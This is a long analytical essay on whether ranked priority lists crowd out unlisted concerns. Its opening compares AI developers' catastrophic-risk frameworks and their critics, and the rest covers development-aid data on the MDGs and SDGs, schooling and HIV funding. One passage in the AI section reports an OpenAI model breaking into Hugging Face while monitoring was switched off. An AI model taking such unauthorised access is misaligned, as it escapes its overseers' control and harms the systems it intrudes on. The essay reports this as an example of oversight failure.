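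Each test removes a different kind of risk. Requiring a plausible path excludes vague fears of AI disaster that don't explain how it would happen. The net-new test excludes help that a search engine could already give. The severity test excludes many harms that affect one person at a time, unless someone counts the victims together. Loss of trust probably fails the tests for measurement and speed. Failing either is enough to keep it off the list, even if OpenAI's staff thought it the most damaging thing their models could do.

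The severity cut-off is also a choice. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it affects thousands of people, while the UK register starts at 1,000 deaths. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. Lowering the number of deaths would add smaller sudden disasters to the list, but not a harm that kills one person a day, because those deaths don't come from a single incident.

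### Choosing what is easy to measure

Critics can fairly say that a measurability test selects risks that are easy to test, which may not be the worst ones. OpenAI does not track nuclear weapons, despite their undoubted severity, because it says nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, so measurement is only part of the reason. It keeps nuclear risk on a secondary list for further research.

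Anthropic gives a similar explanation for part of its own testing. It worries that AI could speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself enough to upset the balance of power between countries. For now it tests only for automated AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Its other reason is that faster AI research could soon bring about the other dangers too. Still, the choice resembles the UN experts' omission of the quality of education.

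Developers answer that a threshold cannot trigger action if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as a risk category, but OpenAI has not defined levels of risk for it as it has for cyberattacks. The company argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which investigators can often recognise only by watching many accounts over time. So adding a risk to a list may not achieve much until someone works out how to measure it or what else should prompt action.

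But whether a harm is measurable depends partly on whether anyone has paid to measure it. Biological testing is fairly advanced because companies and governments have spent years on it. If a company leaves loss of trust off its list because there is no good measure, and then spends little on developing one because the harm isn't listed, the harm can stay off the list indefinitely. Requiring listed harms to be measurable is easier to defend when the company also funds work on the harms this excludes.

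### Harms that build up

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that companies define catastrophe too narrowly. Kasirzadeh mainly criticizes the first version of Anthropic's policy, which covered large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model". The paper predates OpenAI's test of speed or irreversibility, but the objection applies to that test too.

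In some of Kasirzadeh's examples, AI contributes to a disaster through a long chain of causes. Misinformation campaigns could gradually break down trust in democratic institutions, or competition over AI could set off an arms race. In others, the danger comes from many models together. An attacker might combine several models that are each safe alone, or automation across many parts of society might add up to a catastrophe. If ten companies' models each contributed to 500 deaths, the total of 5,000 would be well into OpenAI's range for severe harm, but no company's tests of its own model would reveal that total.

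Developers can reply that a slow harm leaves time to respond. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that its extreme risks usually lack adequate warning signs, and Anthropic says it focuses on prevention where early warnings are hard to get. If a harm kills 500 people a year and someone notices and stops it after two years, it has killed 1,000. Nobody would have that chance with a sudden attack that kills 100,000, so testing for that risk before release is worth far more.

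This reply depends on someone noticing the harm and being able to reverse it. If it takes twenty years to stop, the same slow harm kills 10,000 people. People also tend to underestimate slow harms, as the studies of dramatic and undramatic deaths found. By the time the evidence is clear, businesses and governments may depend on the technology too much to withdraw it. A better test would be whether anyone could detect the harm and undo it in time. OpenAI's wording leaves some room for this, because a slow harm can qualify if it has no feasible remedy, but the company would have to decide whether one exists before it could see the damage.

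Developers also say they are not the right people to solve some of these problems. OpenAI, which removed persuasion from its tracked list in 2025, says many of the challenges need society-wide solutions, and it supports work on recording where digital content comes from. Kasirzadeh admits that predicting long causal chains would be enormously complex, and suggests additional risk frameworks and regulation as well as changes to the companies' own policies. Companies can still give researchers the data they need to study a national loss of trust, even if they cannot calculate their own share of it.

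### The chance of having missed something

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that even a well-chosen list has a further weakness, because it can miss dangers. They found that none of the five companies' frameworks they reviewed provided for estimating the chance of that. They wrote for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they do not speak for all of MIRI. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where even with a better detector you need a way to account for the mines you still can't find.

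Collman and colleagues use persuasion as an example. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. They argue that a company could justify the omission by showing that the chance of catastrophe from persuasion is very low, but not by saying that it does not understand the risk. They want companies to quantify the total risk, including unidentified risks, and to stop when it exceeds the expected benefits.

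Requiring a risk to pass every test makes omissions more likely. If each of OpenAI's five tests wrongly excluded one in ten dangerous risks, and the errors were independent, about 41 per cent of them would fail at least one test (1 − 0.9⁵). The real errors would probably overlap, since a risk that is hard to measure is often hard to describe as well. Overlap would lower the figure, but it would still be above 10 per cent.

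The Frontier Model Forum answers that developers can watch for new dangers and revise their frameworks, but it suggests judging a newly discovered risk by the same four features. Developers could therefore find a slow, widespread harm and still leave it out of the framework because it doesn't meet those criteria. Collman and colleagues reviewed the December 2023 version of OpenAI's framework and considered its mention of unknown dangers inadequate.

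Anthropic now comes closer to giving an overall judgement. Its *Risk Report* rates four threats in words, such as "very low but not negligible". Taking those ratings into account, it concludes that the company's work so far passes a cost-benefit test for society. The ratings cover only the threats Anthropic chose to assess, so they do not measure the danger from other threats. A numerical estimate of that danger would also be hard to trust, because a safety team might underestimate what the list omits, as people did in the fault-tree experiments.

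Listing a risk also does not guarantee that a company will see it coming. Cyberattacks were on OpenAI's list when its model broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A longer list would not have prevented that mistake. The company might have avoided it by allowing for error and requiring monitoring even where it expected no danger.

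## Whether donors moved money toward the listed goals

A list can crowd out other work only if people move money or effort toward what is on it. This is easier to check for the development goals than for most lists, because donors have reported their aid projects before and during both the MDGs and the SDGs. But donors file projects under headings such as "basic health" or "energy", which don't match the goals, so researchers have to decide which projects count toward which goal, and their choices affect the answer.

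### Aid during the MDG years

In *Realizing Agenda 2030* (2017), Sethi, Custer and colleagues at AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, examined $1.5 trillion of aid that 78 donors committed between 2000 and 2013. They sorted this aid retrospectively by the 17 SDGs. Fourteen of the SDGs, which they called "MDG-like", had some counterpart among the MDGs. The other three, covering industry and infrastructure, inequality, and peace and justice, were new. If the MDGs attracted money, aid to the MDG-like group should have grown faster than aid to the new group.

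The researchers sorted the projects using 544 detailed activity codes, such as "primary education: provision of learning materials". They matched each relevant code to one or more of the SDGs' 169 targets, then divided a project's money equally among its activities. For a $100 donation of school supplies and hospital equipment, they credited $50 to education and $50 to health, even if the hospital equipment cost far more. About 40 per cent of projects had no activity code, so they used broader codes to infer what those projects probably included.

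The two groups grew at very different rates, and the order reversed halfway through. The figures below allow for inflation.

| Period | Growth in aid to MDG-like goals | Growth in aid to new goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 76% | 41% |
| 2006–2013 | 7% | 37% |

The early figures are consistent with the list attracting money. Even then, aid to subjects off the list grew by 41 per cent, so they received more money but a smaller share of the total. The listed subjects' advantage disappeared after 2006. Combining growth in the two periods, and ignoring any change between 2005 and 2006, aid grew by 88 per cent for the MDG-like group and 93 per cent for the new group. In a note on rich-country governments, Sethi and colleagues use three-year averages to smooth out yearly jumps. By that measure, aid over the whole period rose by 45 per cent for the MDG-like group and 72 per cent for the new one.

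Donors gave about twice as much in total to the MDG-like group, but that group has 14 goals and the group of new goals has three. That averages about $74 billion for each MDG-like goal and $161 billion for each new one. Sethi and colleagues accept that comparing totals is a weak test, and conclude that donors did not align strongly with the MDGs.

Several things besides the list could explain the pattern, including debt relief, which the researchers counted as MDG-like because the eighth MDG, on global partnership, covers it. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund launched their main programme for heavily indebted poor countries in 1996, before the MDGs existed, and extended it in 2000, 2002 and 2004. The money recorded under partnership peaked a year after each extension, in 2001, 2003 and 2005, and 2005 was the final year of the early period. Part of the 76 per cent was therefore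 probably lenders writing off old loans, and part of the later slowdown may reflect countries completing the programme.

The coding also misses a lot of environmental aid, which may make the later slowdown look worse than it was. The researchers left out projects with only a general environmental label because they could not match them to a particular SDG. Rich countries reported about $35 billion of climate finance for 2010 to 2012, most of it aid, which the study's environmental totals do not appear to include. Spread over three years, that is about a sixth of what the whole MDG-like group received in an average year. Some of it may already be counted under energy, which is in the MDG-like group, but the rest would push the later growth rate above 7 per cent.

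Donors also had their own strong reasons to fund some subjects that the MDGs left out. Peace and justice received $343 billion, nearly twice as much as health and more than any other goal. The United States alone gave $83 billion for it, compared with $64 billion for health, when its official strategy was to reduce instability and terrorism. The coding exaggerates the $343 billion total, because almost 60 per cent of the money went to a target on building effective institutions, which also included vaguely described planning projects from other sectors. When Sethi and colleagues checked the 100 largest projects, about two thirds had a clear connection to peace and justice. They think the goal would still rank first on a more cautious count. National security seems to have offset the list's influence here, as outside pressure for unlisted work could in the earlier budget example.

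Another problem is that the "MDG-like" category is much broader than the MDGs, including universities, power stations and city transport, none of which had an MDG target. If donors had moved money from universities to primary schools, the study's totals for education would not have changed. Sethi and colleagues cite Melamed's finding that the share of aid going to universal primary education quadrupled between 2000 and 2008, while secondary education did not attract similar attention. So a list may strongly affect the specific services it names without changing broader totals.

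Individual donors also differed. US aid to the MDG-like group rose from $5 billion in 2000 to more than $13 billion in 2013. Japanese aid to the group peaked before 2005 and ended the period roughly where it had started.

### Whether aid went where the need was greatest

Thiele, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2007) used narrower categories and an earlier starting point in *Do Donors Target Aid in Line with the Millennium Development Goals?* They compared how donors divided their aid in 1990–92 and in 2002–04.

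| Type of aid | Share of all aid, 1990–92 | Share of all aid, 2002–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic education | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| All other education | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Basic health | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Population programmes, including work on HIV/AIDS and reproductive health | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Basic water and sanitation | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Women in development | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Economic infrastructure | 21.0% | 13.4% |
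| Production, such as farming and industry | 17.7% | 7.3% |

Basic education and basic health gained a good deal of aid share, but water and women's equality, which were also among the MDGs, did not gain any. The comparison also begins several years before even the donors' list of 1996, so it cannot show whether the shift toward education and health came before or after the goals. If it came before, the MDGs may have reflected a change in donors' thinking that was already under way.

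Thiele and colleagues then tested whether countries further from each goal received more of the relevant aid. Their sample had 140 recipient countries, though fewer had data for every measure. For each goal, they compared a measure of need in about 2000, such as the share of children enrolled in primary school, with the relevant aid per person in 2002–04, after allowing for average income and how far citizens could hold their government to account. They used a Tobit model, which is designed for data with many zeros, because smaller donors give nothing to many countries.

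Only hunger and HIV/AIDS passed this test in every version of the analysis. Countries with more undernourishment received more emergency food aid, and those with more HIV received more aid for population programmes, which pay for much of the work on AIDS. When the researchers weighted countries by population, child deaths, maternal deaths and tuberculosis also affected aid for basic health.

None of the 11 major donors studied individually gave more aid for basic education to countries where fewer children enrolled in or completed primary school. Some donors spent little on basic education at all. France spent 19.2 per cent of its aid on education but only 1.2 per cent on basic education. The United Kingdom, by contrast, spent 10 per cent on education and 8.2 per cent on basic education.

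A donor who took the goal literally would have sent money where children were out of school, so more money for primary schools in general is weaker evidence that the goal was guiding decisions. But a donor might sensibly avoid a country whose government could not run the schools the donor paid for. The test also came within three years of the list, and aid agencies often plan further ahead than that.

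Thiele and colleagues suggest that health donors concentrated on targets that were prominent in public debate. HIV/AIDS was prominent and shaped their decisions. Measles immunisation was also an official MDG indicator, but countries with low immunisation rates got no more health aid than others. If publicity explains the difference, a listed target also needed campaigners, journalists or politicians who cared about it to attract more aid. In that case, we can't credit the list with all the money that went to HIV/AIDS, which had powerful advocates.

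### What governments and donors planned

Spending data show what donors did but not why. Fukuda-Parr (2008), in *Are the MDGs Priority in Development Strategies and Aid Programmes?*, looked for signs of the goals in 22 poverty reduction strategies, which poor countries write partly to negotiate with donors, and in the policies of 21 donor programmes. For each national strategy, Fukuda-Parr recorded whether a goal appeared as an important objective, whether it was a core objective, whether it had a plan of action, and whether it had a numerical target.

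Eighteen of the 22 strategies emphatically endorsed the MDGs. More than two thirds had core objectives, action plans and targets for income poverty and primary schooling. Hunger was part of the first MDG and most strategies called it important, but at most six made it a core objective. Decent work and violence against women, which Fukuda-Parr treats as part of the MDG agenda, received even less attention.

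With help from a UN project, many of the governments had estimated how much they would have to invest to meet the goals. None of the 22 strategies referred to these estimates, partly because governments could not raise the money and partly because people doubted the figures. Governments that endorsed the goals but left the costs out of their strategies had not yet moved any money toward them.

Donors departed further from the list. Fifteen of the 21 made peace and security a core priority, although it was not among the MDGs, and 17 did the same for human rights. Thirteen chose income poverty, and 12 chose HIV/AIDS and other global diseases. Donors' policies gave surprisingly little emphasis to maternal and child deaths, even though each had an MDG. Fukuda-Parr concludes that donors relied heavily on the MDGs to describe the purpose of aid but showed little sign of using them to decide where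 to spend it. The policy documents rarely gave budgets, so the review could not confirm this from how donors allocated money.

People in recipient countries did report some influence. Sethi and colleagues drew on a 2014 survey in which officials, business people and leaders of charities and civic groups rated how much the MDGs had affected their government's decisions to pursue reforms. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rating was 3.7 among people working on health and 3.8 among those working on family and gender, but only 2.7 for trade and 2.5 for energy and mining. Reported influence was therefore strongest in the fields that the MDGs covered most directly. The ratings are opinions rather than spending data, and some groups were small, with 33 people in family and gender and 37 in energy and mining.

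About 15 per cent of respondents said the MDGs mattered mainly because they let a government show its credentials to donors, the kind of reward that Bisbee and colleagues include in their model of a leader with a schooling target. More respondents, 21 per cent, chose the goals' help in finding practical solutions as the main reason. A list can evidently influence a government by giving it ideas as well as by offering a reward, and an idea for running clinics better need not take anything away from another service.

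### What changed when the list grew

The SDGs offer another test of the effect of listing, because in 2015 they added subjects that the MDGs had left out. AidData's *Financing Agenda 2030* (2023) covers 2.7 million projects from 2010 to 2021, the last six years of the MDGs and the first six of the SDGs. AidData sorted the projects using software trained on 104,000 that people had already sorted by hand. It included some official loans on harder terms than aid and counted money when donors paid it out, so its totals are not comparable with those in the 2017 study.

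If the SDGs had redirected donors' money, the share going to subjects outside the goals should have fallen after 2015 and stayed down. It fell from 29 per cent in 2015 to 20 per cent in the first few years of the SDGs, but was back at 28 per cent in 2021. Measuring from 2015 exaggerates the drop, because that was the highest year. The share averaged about a quarter in each of the two six-year periods.

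The return to 28 per cent may have causes other than donors losing interest in the goals. AidData treats emergency help for refugees as outside the SDGs, which deal with longer-term development, so a war or refugee crisis can raise the outside share even if donors' long-term priorities stay the same. The pandemic also disrupted spending in the last two years of the data.

A better test is to compare subjects already on the list before 2015 with those added that year. The table shows each subject's share of the money that went to SDG subjects.

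| Subject | Place in the MDGs | 2010–15 | 2016–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Three of the eight goals | 14% | 16% |
| Gender equality | A goal of its own | 1% | 1.4% |
| Water and sanitation | A target within the environment goal | About 5% | Slightly lower |
| Peace, justice and institutions | None | 13% | 11% |
| Inequality | None | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The share of donors' money going to peace and justice fell after it joined the list, as did the share for industry and infrastructure, another new goal. Water's share fell slightly even though the UN had promoted it from a target to a full goal. Inequality's share tripled but was still less than 1 per cent. Health, which had been on the list all along, made the largest gain in the table, partly in response to COVID-19.

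Gender equality is the clearest case of a listed subject that remained poorly funded. It had its own goal in both lists, yet its share rose only from 1 to 1.4 per cent. A broader definition would give a higher figure, because AidData counted a project only if gender equality was an explicit objective, so a maternity clinic or a girls' school might appear under health or education instead. Five other goals, including those on oceans and climate, also received less than 2 per cent each.

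Official enthusiasm for the SDGs also didn't reliably lead to spending on them. Of 89 donors with records for both periods, 33 increased both their spending on SDG subjects and the share of their budget that went to them. All 33 had written the SDGs into their main policies. But Denmark built its whole aid strategy on the SDGs, and then spent $1.1 billion less on SDG subjects than in the previous six years and $1.4 billion more on other things. Writing the goals into policy may help, but donors that already favoured the same subjects would also find it easiest to adopt such policies.

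Research on other effects of the SDGs supports the same conclusion. In *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), Biermann, Hickmann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies. They found that the goals had mostly changed how people understand and talk about sustainable development, and had rarely changed laws or how governments allocate resources.

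One explanation is that the SDG list was too long to guide donors. A donor could keep nearly all of its existing projects and match each one to an SDG. This would support Vandemoortele's warning that adding every worthy subject to the MDGs would defeat their purpose. But the evidence that the shorter MDG list moved money is mixed, so length may not be the main reason. Donors also tend to keep funding the same areas. In ten of the 17 goal areas, the largest donor was the same before and after 2015.

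### Chronic diseases, left out and then listed

Chronic, or non-communicable, diseases such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease allow a before-and-after comparison within health. The MDGs had goals for child deaths, maternal deaths, and HIV/AIDS, malaria and other diseases, but none for chronic disease. In 2015, SDG target 3.4 called for a one-third cut in early deaths from chronic diseases by 2030. Varghese, Prem and colleagues reported in *Fourth UNHLM on noncommunicable diseases 2025* (2025) that these diseases account for 74 per cent of all deaths and that most countries were not on course to meet the target.

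If leaving chronic diseases off the MDGs had reduced their funding, their share of health aid should have fallen after 2001 and risen after the SDGs included them in 2015. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and effectiveness of bilateral and multilateral development assistance for health*, found that the share was 1 per cent in 1990 and 2 per cent in 2022. Donors were already neglecting chronic diseases a decade before the MDGs, so the MDGs can't have caused that neglect. They may still have prolonged it, since donors might have responded sooner to the growing number of patients if they had not been concentrating on the diseases the MDGs listed.

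Listing chronic diseases in the SDGs has not brought them much more aid either. Their share of health aid rose by only one percentage point between 1990 and 2022, and some of that increase may well have come before the SDGs were adopted in 2015. Governments had already signed a UN declaration on chronic diseases in 2011, and in 2013 the World Health Assembly adopted a plan of action and a system for monitoring progress. These earlier commitments make it harder to attribute any increase after 2015 to the SDGs.

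The amount of money has also been unstable. According to *Trends in Development Assistance for Health* (2024), from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, aid for chronic diseases grew for about ten years, then fell by 34.4 per cent between 2020 and 2023, after the diseases had joined the list. The pandemic may have caused the fall, since donors were paying for vaccines and emergency care. The most recent estimate of these diseases' share of health aid is 2.5 per cent, from a 2026 analysis of two decades of aid reported in The Global Surgery Foundation's *Non-communicable diseases receive just 2.5% of health aid*. This is slightly higher than the 2022 figure, but it is not evidence of a recent rise because the analysis covers so many years.

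The diseases that the MDGs named have received far more aid. Before COVID-19, about a third of health aid went to HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and another third to mothers, babies and children, according to *Global Health's Evolution and Search for Identity*. Those subjects also had organisations built to fund them. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the US government's AIDS programme, PEPFAR, both began in 2002–03. Chronic diseases got a target in 2015 but no fund of similar size, and charities and foundations have handled the largest share of aid for these diseases. A target may work very differently when it has a large fund behind it, and the spending data can't separate the effect of the MDGs from the effect of the funds.

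Donors also have reasons to give chronic diseases less aid than their death toll suggests. Many of the people who die from them are old, and some of the best remedies, such as taxes on tobacco, need laws more than foreign money. These reasons might justify a share of aid well below 74 per cent, but they don't obviously justify 2 per cent, and they don't explain why donors changed so little after agreeing to a target in 2015.

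Donors have recently cut aid even for subjects on the list. IHME's *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025) estimated that health aid fell by 21 per cent, from $49.6 billion in 2024 to $39.1 billion in 2025. The United States accounted for more than $9 billion of the fall. In 2026 the largest drop came from the United Kingdom, while Japan gave more, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). The MDGs named malaria, and the SDGs name both malaria and tuberculosis. Yet the OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) shows that the steepest percentage cuts in health aid fell on infectious diseases, with aid down by 60 per cent for malaria and 57 per cent for tuberculosis.

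## Whether gains for listed goals came at the expense of unlisted ones

Researchers have looked most closely at schooling and health to see whether gains for one service came at the expense of another. In schooling, they compared primary education, which had an MDG target, with the levels above it. In health, aid for HIV/AIDS grew so fast that people working on other diseases feared for their funding.

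### Primary schools and the levels above them

Bisbee and colleagues used UNESCO figures from 1980 to 2010 to compare primary school enrolment with a combined rate for secondary and tertiary enrolment. They dropped countries with fewer than ten years of data and estimated the missing values for the remaining 114. However, most of their regressions have enough observations for 165 countries, so the regressions may still include some of the dropped countries. The table gives average enrolment before and after the Millennium Declaration. Rates can exceed 100 per cent because some pupils are outside the official age range.

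| Countries | Primary, 1980–99 | Primary, 2000–10 | Secondary and tertiary, 1980–99 | Secondary and tertiary, 2000–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.1% | 102.6% | 58.7% | 72.2% |
| Income per person of $1,000 or less in 2000 | 80.7% | 95.5% | 31.7% | 43.4% |

Across all countries, enrolment at the higher, unlisted levels of schooling rose by more than 13 points, about twice the gain for primary schools. But many countries already had nearly every child in primary school and had little room to improve. In the poorest countries, which had more room, primary enrolment rose about 3 points more than enrolment at the higher levels.

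Averages like these also reflect trends that began long before the goals. Bisbee and colleagues therefore estimated what changed after 2000 beyond each country's own trend, controlling for aid, whether the country was a democracy, and transparency (how much economic and social data its government published).

| What they measured | Change after 2000 | Where the change was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in primary enrolment | Faster | Less transparent states |
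| Gap between primary and higher enrolment | Wider by 1.9 to 2.5 points on average | Non-democracies |
| Long-run balance between the two | Shifted toward primary | Less transparent states |
| Yearly growth in higher enrolment | No clear change once aid is taken into account | Less transparent states, where growth was slightly faster |

The extra growth in primary enrolment was substantial in countries that were far behind. On a scale where 100 is the highest rate in the data, a country at 80 would have gained roughly one extra point a year, and a country at 95 about a third of a point. The gap widened mainly in non-democracies, by 4.4 points, compared with 0.3 points in democracies.

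A wider gap could mean that primary schools gained, that higher levels lost, or both. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also write that the rise in primary enrolment came with "a decline in secondary enrollment", which their separate test of the higher levels doesn't show. The estimated change there was slightly positive, with a margin of error wide enough to include a small slowdown. Their theory also predicts that unaccountable governments will cut secondary schooling most readily, yet less transparent states did a little better at the higher levels after 2000. The data therefore show that the listed level improved relative to the unlisted ones, but not that the goals crowded out secondary schooling.

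Secondary schooling might still have grown faster without the goals, as Bisbee and colleagues believe. But the period they studied was too short to capture most of the benefit secondary schools could expect from having more primary pupils. A child who started a six-year primary course in 2001 would not have reached secondary school until 2007, and their data end in 2010. Any harm from moving teachers or money away from secondary schools would have appeared sooner.

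Bisbee and colleagues do not claim that the MDGs caused these changes. The goals applied to every country at once, so there was no comparison group. Other changes around 2000 could have had the same effect, such as debt relief or the abolition of primary school fees, which Uganda abolished in 1997 and Kenya in 2003. Clemens (2004), in *The Long Walk to School*, argued that economic conditions and parents' education affect enrolment more than education policy does. Both change slowly, so they explain long-term growth in enrolment better than they explain a sudden acceleration after 2000.

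The finding about less transparent states also rests on weaker data than the rest, so some of the reported gain might not be real. The transparency index is based on how often governments fail to report statistics, so the researchers probably had to estimate more enrolment figures for the least transparent states. A government that wants credit for meeting a target also has a reason to exaggerate its primary enrolment, and outsiders would find this hardest to detect in a secretive state.

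Aid explains little of the change in enrolment, although donors favoured primary education, the listed level. In the poorest countries, aid for primary education rose from an average of $0.66 per person before 2000 to $1.27 afterwards, while aid for secondary education, which was unlisted, fell from $0.28 to $0.19. That was an absolute loss, but the amounts were tiny. Bisbee and colleagues found that the additional primary aid could explain only a small fraction of the additional primary enrolment, and even that might have been due to chance. Governments may have been responding to their own citizens, or to the embarrassment of falling behind. The reasons probably differ by subject, since a study by Helena Skagerlind, cited by Bisbee and colleagues, found that conditions attached to aid were among the strongest influences on policy for women's empowerment.

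### Whether money for HIV/AIDS displaced other health care

Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein (2013) calculated in *The Power of Numbers* that rich-country governments' average annual commitments to controlling HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases rose from $0.4 billion in 1995–2000 to $5.7 billion in 2007–11, in 2011 prices. Commitments in the OECD's separate category for health rose from $2.3 billion to $5.3 billion. HIV's share of the two categories combined rose from 15 to 52 per cent, while the money for other health work more than doubled.

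Jeremy Shiffman examined an earlier part of this growth in *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* (2008), using data from 1992 to 2005. He concluded that HIV/AIDS funding was probably displacing aid for other health issues, but that a quadrupling of total aid for health and population had lessened the effect. The comparison was descriptive, so it could not separate the effect of HIV funding from other influences on donors' decisions.

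Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, measured displacement in dollars, so that a loss of share alone would not count. Using data from 1991 to 2007 for 44 countries that had HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and a weak health system, they tested whether a country that received more HIV aid got less for other health work in the same year or the next. They controlled for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends, national income and the previous year's funding.

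| Type of aid | Change linked to a 1% rise in a country's HIV aid |
|---|---|
| General health services | Down 0.09% in the same year |
| Malaria | Down 11% a year later |
| Tuberculosis | None detected |
| All other health work | None detected |

The effect on general health services is small but believable. At that rate, a tenfold rise in HIV aid would leave a country with about 18 per cent less aid for general health services than it would otherwise have had. The malaria figure can't be right, because it implies that a 10 per cent rise in HIV aid would cut a country's malaria aid by nearly two thirds within a year, and that a doubling would remove almost all of it. HIV aid grew many times over without malaria aid disappearing. An error that large also casts doubt on the model, so the result is at best evidence that malaria lost some aid.

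The effects were not statistically detectable in countries where no more than 1 per cent of adults had HIV. Lordan and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that donors had less incentive to divert money where HIV attracted less media pressure. But the estimates for malaria and general health services were still negative, at a little over 40 per cent of their former size. With fewer observations, the analysis could easily miss a real effect of that size. Their explanation for tuberculosis is more convincing. HIV makes people infected with tuberculosis much more likely to fall ill with it, so a donor fighting one disease has a reason to fund the other.

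Malaria was listed in the same MDG as HIV/AIDS, but that did not protect it from losses. General health services had no goal of their own and lost a little, but most of the "other" health work also had no goal of its own and showed no loss. This is not the pattern we would expect if listing decided which areas gained and which lost.

The goals also did not produce most of the HIV money. In a case study for the Power of Numbers project, Nattrass argues that activists had begun to win funding for HIV before the MDGs existed. Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, made sure that HIV was on the list and then used the goal to campaign for more funding. The US government became the biggest single source of money through its AIDS programme, PEPFAR, although Bisbee and colleagues note that the United States was a conspicuous exception among donors, most of which endorsed the MDGs. Studies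 of HIV aid are therefore good evidence of how a sudden increase in money for one cause affects other work, but weaker evidence of the effects of putting a subject on a list.

### What happened in clinics

When aid for a service falls, governments can make up the difference, so patients don't always get less of it. Patients can also get less of a service whose funding hasn't fallen, for example if a vaccination programme keeps its entire budget but loses its nurses to an AIDS clinic that pays better.

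Grépin (2012) studied how HIV donor funding affected other health services in sub-Saharan Africa from 2003 to 2010. In some countries, HIV aid crowded out childhood immunisation, especially where health workers were scarcest. Some maternal services, such as blood tests during pregnancy, may have benefited. This difference makes sense if staff time is the main constraint, since a laboratory set up to test for HIV can run other blood tests as well, but a nurse treating AIDS patients can't vaccinate children at the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom draw the same distinction between tasks that compete for effort and tasks that make each other easier. Immunisation was also a listed service, since measles vaccination was an MDG indicator.

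Other studies disagree about how common such losses were. In *Aid Externalities*, Lee and Platas Izama (2015) compared changes in African countries that did and did not receive PEPFAR money, and found support for critics' claim that the programme had damaged wider public health systems. In Rwanda, Shepard and colleagues counted vaccinations, child check-ups and hospital stays unrelated to AIDS at individual health centres. According to Medical Xpress (2012), they found "neither prominent diversions nor enhancement effects" on most measures after the centres introduced AIDS services, although centres with those services did better on preventive care, including childhood vaccination.

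The AIDS epidemic could account for some of the damage that critics blame on AIDS money. *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa* used household surveys from 14 countries, covering children born between 1988 and 2005. Nearly all measures of care during pregnancy, care at birth and immunisation got worse, especially where AIDS had spread most. Much of this decline happened before the large increases in aid. AIDS kills nurses and fills hospital beds whether or not donors respond. Because donors sent more AIDS money to countries with worse epidemics, a study that does not fully allow for the epidemic will attribute harm done by the disease to the money.

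The most favourable results come from *Assessing PEPFAR's Impact*, an analysis by KFF, a US health policy organisation, and researchers at Brandeis University. It compares 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with 67 that received little or none, before and after the programme started in 2004. By 2018, child mortality in PEPFAR countries was 35 per cent lower than the comparison predicted, maternal mortality was 25 per cent lower, and measles immunisation was 9 per cent higher. Anaemia in women was the only one of seven measures that did not improve significantly, and none got worse.

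If PEPFAR caused these gains, we would expect them to be larger where it spent more, but for immunisation they were not.

| Measure | High-spending countries | Medium-spending countries | Low-spending countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child mortality | −40.5% | −30.4% | −32.4% |
| Maternal mortality | −26.1% | −29.0% | −18.9% |
| Measles immunisation | +9.5% | +6.7% | +10.8% |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough immunisation | +12.5% | +8.7% | +12.8% |

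Child mortality fell by almost a third even in countries where PEPFAR spent little. HIV accounted for only about 5 per cent of child deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2003, so preventing HIV deaths can't explain most of that fall. KFF estimates that, besides funding HIV treatment, PEPFAR spent over $1 billion a year on health workers, laboratories and other parts of health systems, and *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries* cites an estimate that it trained 342,000 health workers. But the countries it chose may also have been improving for other reasons, including money from other donors. One version of the analysis that adjusted for other donors' spending each year gave different results, which KFF thinks may be because that spending is hard to separate from PEPFAR's.

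The study still counts against the idea that HIV money caused widespread and lasting damage to maternal and child health, but it does not rule out the local losses that Grépin found. A country's average immunisation rate can rise over 14 years even if some districts lose their vaccination staff for several years, and a programme that initially takes nurses from other clinics may later train enough to replace them. The peer-reviewed version, *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries*, contrasts its broad, long-term data with earlier, narrower studies that found crowding out. Its findings and theirs could both be correct for the places and periods they examined.

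### Agendas that the goals narrowed

Enrolment and immunisation are easy to study because people count them, but many of the subjects that critics say the MDGs harmed had no good statistics. The Power of Numbers project examined these subjects through 11 case studies, each on one goal or target. Its researchers traced where each goal came from and who argued for it, then looked at what happened to priorities, funding and the way people talked about the subject. They focused on international policy rather than particular countries.

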